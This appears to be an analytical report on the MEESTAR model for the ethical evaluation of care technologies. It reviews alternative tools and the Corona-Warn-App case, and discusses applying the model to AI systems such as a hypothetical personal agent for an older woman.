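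Klein and Schlömer found that professional caregivers in Frankfurt saw themselves as both promoting people's autonomy and restricting it, because they felt responsible for those people's safety. Design can remove part of this conflict. For example, an emergency stop and a fall sensor make it less dangerous to shower alone. But a resident may want to shower at two in the morning, when the only nurse on duty may be too far away to help. Even if the group ranks autonomy highly, it still has to decide whether the bathroom should be unlocked at night for this resident, given her risk of falling.

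A fixed order of values would settle the case, but it would settle others badly. Always putting safety before privacy would give an argument for a camera in every bathroom, while always putting privacy first would deny a fall sensor to a person with dementia who could not consent to one. This is the best reason for leaving the balance to the people involved, as MEESTAR does. The 1991 guideline on technology assessment by the Association of German Engineers, which Weber and Wackerbarth discuss in their chapter in Maring, also leaves evaluators to work out which values matter in a given case and how they relate. It has eight areas of value and states that some of them compete, for instance profitability and environmental quality.

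The drawback of this freedom is that somebody has to make the final decision. If a care home's management pays for the system and chairs the meeting, "negotiating the balance" may mean that management decides and then informs the residents. A rule would at least give residents some basis for an appeal. MEESTAR² might also give them some basis if the group had to write down which dimension it gave less weight and why.

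### Questions or points

Other researchers have tried to get closer to a decision by combining MEESTAR with another method or by building a different tool. Weber's list of talks, *Vortragsliste*, includes a poster he made with Ulrike Scorna on "Action Sheets" and MEESTAR as two methods of evaluation. According to Grüber and Loevskaya, the research project HaptiVisT combined the two. They compare Action Sheets to the Ethics Canvas, whose users work through questions in a set order and identify problems for which developers then look for technical solutions. If Action Sheets work in a similar way, combining them with MEESTAR makes sense as a response to the complaint about missing guidance. The combination does not provide a standard for the grades or a way to rank values.

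The AMICAI method is more technical. It combines normative assumptions, such as MEESTAR's dimensions, with factors from technical risk assessment. Its developers wanted ethical, legal and social questions to have a place in every phase of a project run by people who think like engineers. They describe the analysis as quantitative, an approach Weber and his co-authors had avoided in MEESTAR.

Patrick Fehling went furthest towards a number with B-TiP, a tool he published in 2020 for assessing care technologies that are ready for the market. He believed that many of them fail to reach everyday care because people find it hard to judge their usefulness, and he wanted nurses, relatives and people in need of care to be able to do so without training. Grüber and Loevskaya describe how it works:

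1. The users check three preconditions: money, suitable rooms and infrastructure, and certification with data protection. If one is missing, they stop.
2. They consider four areas of care and safety, including bodily care with medication, and the detection of dangers. An improvement scores +1 and a deterioration −1. They continue only if the total is above zero.
3. They consider five further topics, such as ease of use and how the person in need of care feels. Professional and family carers alone judge whether the technology relieves them of strenuous work.

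The higher the total, the stronger the case for using the technology. The advantages are that benefits count towards the total, two products can be compared, and a family that must soon choose an emergency-call device gets an answer. MEESTAR does not guarantee one. The scoring tool also allows for differences of view between carers and the people they care for, and some of its questions are for one side only.

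But a device that improves three of the four areas in the second step and makes dangers harder to detect scores +2, and the assessment continues. It loses one point whether it occasionally distracts a nurse or regularly hides falls. Grüber and Loevskaya make the same objection and add that some losses cannot be made up for at all. They also doubt that a total means much unless it is compared with another product's. In a MEESTAR workshop, the missed falls could receive stage III or IV under safety, and help with washing would not change that grade. B-TiP therefore gives conflicting values equal weight, and it is hard to think of an ethical theory that would support this.

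The reviewers suggest that the most useful part of B-TiP may be what people say to each other while deciding on the points, which would make it a discussion tool after all. No one had tested B-TiP in practice when the reviewers wrote.

Grüber and Loevskaya (2021), in *Supporting Ethical Decision Making*, present FreTiP, a question-based tool that their institute developed in 2020 during a project on digital technology in Berlin hospitals, nursing homes and home care. The name is a German abbreviation for questions on ethical reflection about digital technologies in nursing practice. In their preparatory review, they do not count usefulness as an ethical value, but they report from the project that it affects how people see ethical questions. This bears on MEESTAR's separation of problems and benefits. Nurses who find that a device wastes their time will not use it, and then its ethics hardly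 matter. The reviewers also suspect that people who expect a great benefit will find it harder to admit that an ethical problem should limit the device's use. Expectations of benefit can therefore influence the grades even when the rules exclude benefits from the grading. The reviewers want people to state these expectations openly, which seems wiser than hoping that participants will forget them.

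### Assessing a device without asking what good care is

Some care ethicists would reject listing values and checking a device against them. Klein and Schlömer take this objection from a review of the literature on care robots by Tijs Vandemeulebroucke, Bernadette Dierckx de Casterlé and Chris Gastmans. The three distinguish approaches based on moral duties, on principles, on lists of human goods, and on the care relationship. They find the first two too narrow because people who use them treat robots as neutral instruments that either promote an older person's well-being or fail to. Such people assess the robot but don't ask how its use would affect care itself. Klein and Schlömer concede that MEESTAR could belong with the approaches based on duties and principles.

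They answer that much may depend on how people use the instrument. They point to Weber's discursive reading and suggest that a discussion can be more open than a list of headings. They leave the matter unsettled, saying only that involving older people and caregivers from the start reveals how these groups see things and why.

Their focus groups support this answer up to a point, since the participants were plainly discussing what good care is while using MEESTAR. One caregiver said of the personal relationship, "From my point of view, this is what constitutes care", and found it completely missing from the robotic shower, but still thought the machine was a good idea as an aid. The participants seemed to agree that the personal relationship must not disappear, and that any time saved should go to care tasks that understaffed teams now neglect.

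The caregiver's point does not appear in the residents' uniform stage II grades. Developers also cannot resolve it through design, because a care home's management decides whether to use the time saved for conversation or to reduce staff. A group could raise this under the dimension of care at the organisational level, but only if someone in the group already thinks of washing as more than getting a person clean.

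Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred version of value sensitive design starts from that idea. Grüber and Loevskaya explain that it takes its values from Joan Tronto's account of good care practice and makes the ethicist an equal member of the design team. Designers therefore have to understand the practice before they assess the robot. That order is better for a machine that takes over part of a nurse's work. The approach also gives the ethicist much more influence than MEESTAR's authors wanted. A nurse who disagrees with Tronto about good care would have the same complaint that Weber has about preset dimensions.

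## Can the model be used for AI systems?

There is little direct evidence on whether MEESTAR can be used for AI systems. Researchers have applied the model well beyond elder care, but published MEESTAR evaluations of AI in care from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and there may be none. Most of the argument is therefore based on related cases and the model's own rules.

### Beyond elder care

D'Angelo, Haltaufderheide and colleagues (2022) write in *Ethische Annäherungen an die Corona-Warn-App*, a chapter on Germany's contact-tracing app, that projects have used MEESTAR on technologies ranging from support for young people with disabilities to telemedicine. They add that it helped to improve these technologies, but their only source for this is the 2013 publication that introduced the model, which is too early to be good evidence of what the model achieved.

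Engineers applied MEESTAR in factories. *MATE robots simplifying my work* (2017) deals with systems that help workers operate automated production machines. It combines MEESTAR with the law on workplace systems and the needs of vulnerable users. *Methodological Approach for the Design of a Complex Inclusive Human-Machine System* (2017) matches the dimensions with legal requirements, for example privacy with the EU right to data protection. This gives engineers a definite minimum, although privacy in MEESTAR covers more than data. In the same work, the analysis begins by identifying the dimensions relevant to the scenario. This saves time, but a group may drop a dimension because nobody has thought about it, which weakens the protection against blind spots.

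### An app for a whole population

The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, released the Corona-Warn-App for the federal government in June 2020. The app alerted people who had been near someone who later tested positive for COVID-19. Phones registered each other by Bluetooth, estimated how close they were and for how long, and stored the contact for 14 days. When an infected user agreed to share the test result, the other phones calculated a risk score and warned their owners if it passed a threshold.

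D'Angelo and colleagues found many existing evaluation models too narrow or too closely tied to one kind of technology. They chose MEESTAR because it could be adapted and covered how people live with a technology as well as what it is supposed to do. They worked through the seven dimensions but did not describe a workshop or assign the app any stages.

Under participation, they noted that people needed a fairly recent smartphone, the skill to use it and the ability to understand a warning. This was also a problem of justice, since better-off people could expect more than their share of the protection. Under self-conception, they worried that users would come to see themselves and others as risks. A warning did not tell them whether they had stood near a stranger in the supermarket or talked to a close friend, so users could hardly judge what to do beyond the standard advice. The problem under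 autonomy was that the app gave people information and asked for their agreement step by step, but nobody checked whether they had understood. Ethicists have long criticised this kind of consent as insufficient.

D'Angelo and colleagues' analysis of privacy and safety is the most useful part of their work for later users of the model. Storing contacts on the phones protected people's privacy, but it also prevented health authorities from using the data to warn contacts directly and researchers from using it to study the pandemic. They conclude that the main ethical trade-offs lie between the dimensions and depend on particular design choices, in this case decentralised storage. A grid that grades each dimension separately has no place to record such trade-offs.

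The model is also hard to apply to a population because it was built around one person who needs help. D'Angelo and colleagues do not raise the difficulties that follow, but their findings suggest them. The individual level no longer has a single answer, since participation might be at stage I for a student with a new phone and at stage III for an 85-year-old without one. A group using the model would have to grade several kinds of user and then decide how much the worst grade should count. The app also affects people who never install it.

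Consent also plays a different role. MEESTAR lets people accept slight harm for their own gain, but somebody who stays at home after a warning mostly protects others. Her own gain may not outweigh her loss, and her consent cannot settle whether the arrangement is fair to everyone. The people concerned cannot all meet to negotiate the balance of gains and losses, so a parliament or government has to do it for them, and a workshop can at best advise. On the social level, the task becomes easier in one respect, because participants can look at who has installed the system instead of having to imagine one that everyone uses.

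In the earlier chapter, MEESTAR was called only a starting point. In 2023, Haltaufderheide and co-authors proposed their own framework for contact tracing, which uses solidarity as an important guiding concept and qualitative social research as its empirical basis. Solidarity suits contact tracing better than weighing one person's harms and benefits, because users of the technology carry burdens for each other.

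The app used fixed rules to calculate its score from distance, duration and likely infectiousness. We can therefore learn something from the case about using MEESTAR at a large scale, but very little about using it on software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

### Why the model might transfer

MEESTAR's users judge people and technology together, and many of the problems with AI in care come from how people organise work around it. The German project ETAP, which ran from 2022 to 2025 and involved seven care homes, is a good example, although it took its ethics criteria from medical and nursing ethics and its presentation does not name MEESTAR. Sensors and AI in a resident's room detect when somebody gets up or falls. They send an alert to a nurse's mobile device, and after a fall they save a 30-second video in which the resident is not directly recognisable.

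BAGFW's *KI in der Pflege* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop held by the umbrella body of Germany's welfare associations, includes comments from ETAP's interviews and focus groups with nurses. One nurse worried that the technology could give employers more control over staff. Another wanted to keep the personal relationship with residents. Workshop participants asked what staff should do with any time they saved. A group using MEESTAR could have found all of these points on the model's organisational level. But the notes of the discussion contain nothing about missed falls, false alarms or changes to the software. People can evidently discuss an AI system in care sensibly without reaching the questions specific to AI, and nothing in MEESTAR's seven headings would have ensured that they did.

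Karsten Weber and Heiner Fangerau, two of MEESTAR's authors, co-wrote a commentary that supports the wide view. In *Machine Learning Healthcare Applications (ML-HCAs) Are No Stand-Alone Systems*, Gerhards, Weber, Bittner and Fangerau (2020) treat medical machine learning as part of an ecosystem. They argue that such applications could significantly change a whole healthcare system, and that one can expect this without assuming the technology is disruptive. They call for a broader approach to ethics and to health technology assessment, the systematic study of what a medical technology does before others decide whether to use it or pay for it.

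This is close to the idea of a socio-technical arrangement. An accurate program for reading X-rays may still change what young doctors learn, or which patients a specialist sees. But the commentary is about what an assessment should cover, and doesn't establish that MEESTAR can cover it. The ecosystem argument even creates a difficulty for the model, because a MEESTAR group needs one concrete case, and the case becomes less concrete as the group includes more of the healthcare system.

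A smaller problem is that the model's seven original dimensions may leave out something important about AI, such as who is responsible when a nurse follows a wrong recommendation. A group that thinks so can add a dimension.

### A personal agent for an older user

No critic of MEESTAR seems to have published an argument against using it on AI. The objections here are this report's own analysis, based on the model's conditions that a group evaluates one concrete case, for a limited time, and knows what the technology does.

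Suppose the 84-year-old woman with motion sensors in her flat gets a personal AI agent. It reads and answers her email, does her shopping, pays her bills and attempts most other things she asks for. The first condition is met, because there is a particular woman with a particular daughter, bank account and state of health. The condition would not be met for the company that makes the agent, which must choose a design before it knows any of its users.

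The other two conditions are hard to meet even in her flat. Someone could list everything the motion sensors do, but not everything the agent might do, since next week the woman may ask it to contest a parking fine or find her a lodger. It may also handle the same request differently on different days. A group can imagine the agent ordering the wrong medicine, but the right stage depends on whether this happens once in ten orders or once in ten thousand, which the group cannot learn by imagining it. Even if the group settles on stage II, somebody has to test whether the proposed measures work on unpredictable software, and MEESTAR includes no tests.

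Grades lapse when circumstances change, but the family may not notice when an update is what changed. They would usually notice if her memory got worse or a new nurse arrived. If the provider replaces the model behind the agent overnight, though, they could go on relying on grades that no longer apply. Updates can also add functions. The Corona-Warn-App later offered event check-ins and storage for vaccination certificates, neither of which was among the three functions that D'Angelo and colleagues had analysed.

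If the group evaluates only eight functions (reading email, sending email, buying groceries, ordering medicine, paying bills, booking appointments, giving reminders and answering questions about health), it has to make 168 judgements, 21 for each function. At five minutes per judgement, this would take 14 hours, or nearly five sessions of the length that tired some participants in Frankfurt. Repeating the evaluation after each of four major updates a year would take another 56 hours.

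This estimate is crude, because many of the 168 judgements would take seconds and, after an update, the group could regrade only the functions that had changed. It could also grade the whole agent as one application, which would take only 21 judgements, but then a medication reminder and access to her savings would get the same grade. The team in Gelsenkirchen had good reason to grade its three functions separately, since the functions ended up at three different stages.

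The estimate may also be too low, because functions interact and eight functions form 28 pairs. For example, an agent that reads email and pays bills might pay a fraudster. A group that graded these two functions one after the other could miss this, because a fraudulent email does little harm if the agent can only read it, and paying bills is safe enough if the bills are real.

It would probably be better to evaluate what the agent is allowed to do. The woman might let it draft emails but not send them, and let it spend up to 50 euros a week at three shops she already uses. The group can then assess this fixed set of permissions and meet again when somebody wants to extend it. A German workshop guide from BzKJ, the federal agency that protects children and young people in the media, contains a similar step. The group first settles which digital system it is discussing, for example a particular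 chatbot with certain functions rather than chatbots in general, and then lists the system's main features and uses.

Limiting the agent's permissions does not solve every problem. The woman may stop writing to her friends in her own words even if the agent only drafts messages, and an update can change the advice it gives her without changing what it is allowed to do. If her daughter sets the limits, the group also has to consider them under the dimension of autonomy. Still, an unexpected action within these limits would usually do her less harm, which makes the stages easier to assign.

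Developers need more continuous ethical evaluation. *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) describes how ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars worked with engineers for more than four years on a service robot for older people. An embedded expert can raise a problem when it comes up, without waiting for the next workshop. However, this takes a lot of expert time, and Breuer and colleagues acknowledge a common concern that the literature on such collaborations reports few clear effects. Developers will also keep updating a system after the research project has ended.

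### Two methods made for AI

Two newer methods deal with some of what MEESTAR leaves out. Lipprandt, Klausen and Röhrig (2023), in *Methodology for the Description of Socio-Technical Systems*, set out four steps for describing AI applications and systems that support clinical decisions:

1. Identify the application and collect detailed information about it.
2. Establish which regulations apply and what ethical implications it has.
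3. Describe the technology, including whether it goes on learning, which data it uses and whether another institution could run it.
4. Work out how people interact with it, and which errors and hazards could result.

They tried the method on three research projects: a safety box for people on ventilators at home, an app that helps doctors plan treatment for kidney disease, and a system that helps surgeons cut in the right place. They found they could not describe the technology and its use properly without direct contact with the researchers or a real user. A family using a commercial AI agent is unlikely to have such a contact at the company.

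The method produces a description but no grades. Lipprandt and colleagues mention MEESTAR only as an ethical assessment that one could add. The two would fit together quite well, since a MEESTAR group needs a good description before it starts, and the third and fourth steps contain the technical questions that were missing from the discussion of fall detection. Their examples of ethical dimensions also suggest what to add to the original seven. Autonomy, privacy, justice and care appear on both lists, while responsibility, transparency and trust are new. They also warn that both interviewers and interviewees tend to stress risks, which MEESTAR's one-sided scale would not correct.

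The second method comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. *Implementing AI ethics* (Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, 2025) extends VCIO, a model that Sebastian Hallensleben and colleagues published in 2020. The letters stand for values, criteria, indicators and observables, and the Karlsruhe version, VPCIO, adds principles after values. A value is a state worth having, such as justice, and a principle is guidance on how to act. Criteria define what counts as meeting these aims. Indicators are questions used to check the criteria, and observables are the possible answers, arranged in levels. In an example from the earlier model, the value is transparency, the criterion is documentation of how the system operates, and one indicator is whether anyone has documented the system's characteristics.

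For the woman's agent, an indicator might be whether she can see every purchase and the reason for it, with answers ranging from "always" to "never". A developer can design the agent to meet this indicator, and after an update an oversight body can recheck it in much less than 14 hours. Martin and colleagues want ethical requirements to apply throughout a system's life, including to each updated version. On this point, VPCIO is better suited to AI than MEESTAR.

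This model also has trouble with systems that serve many purposes, though. Martin and colleagues developed it for a robot that explores radiological hazards and tested it on a face-swapping system. They say that people must adapt the indicators to each context. An agent that both shops and answers medical questions would need several sets of indicators, and somebody would have to predict which ones.

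Indicators also work best for things an outsider can check. The woman's purchase log could be in order even though she no longer trusts herself to answer a letter. A MEESTAR group would have a reason to ask her about that under self-conception. An evaluation could sensibly use the four steps to describe the agent and MEESTAR to discuss her situation, then turn the problems an outsider can check into indicators for use after each update. This is a suggestion, and no published project appears to have tried it.
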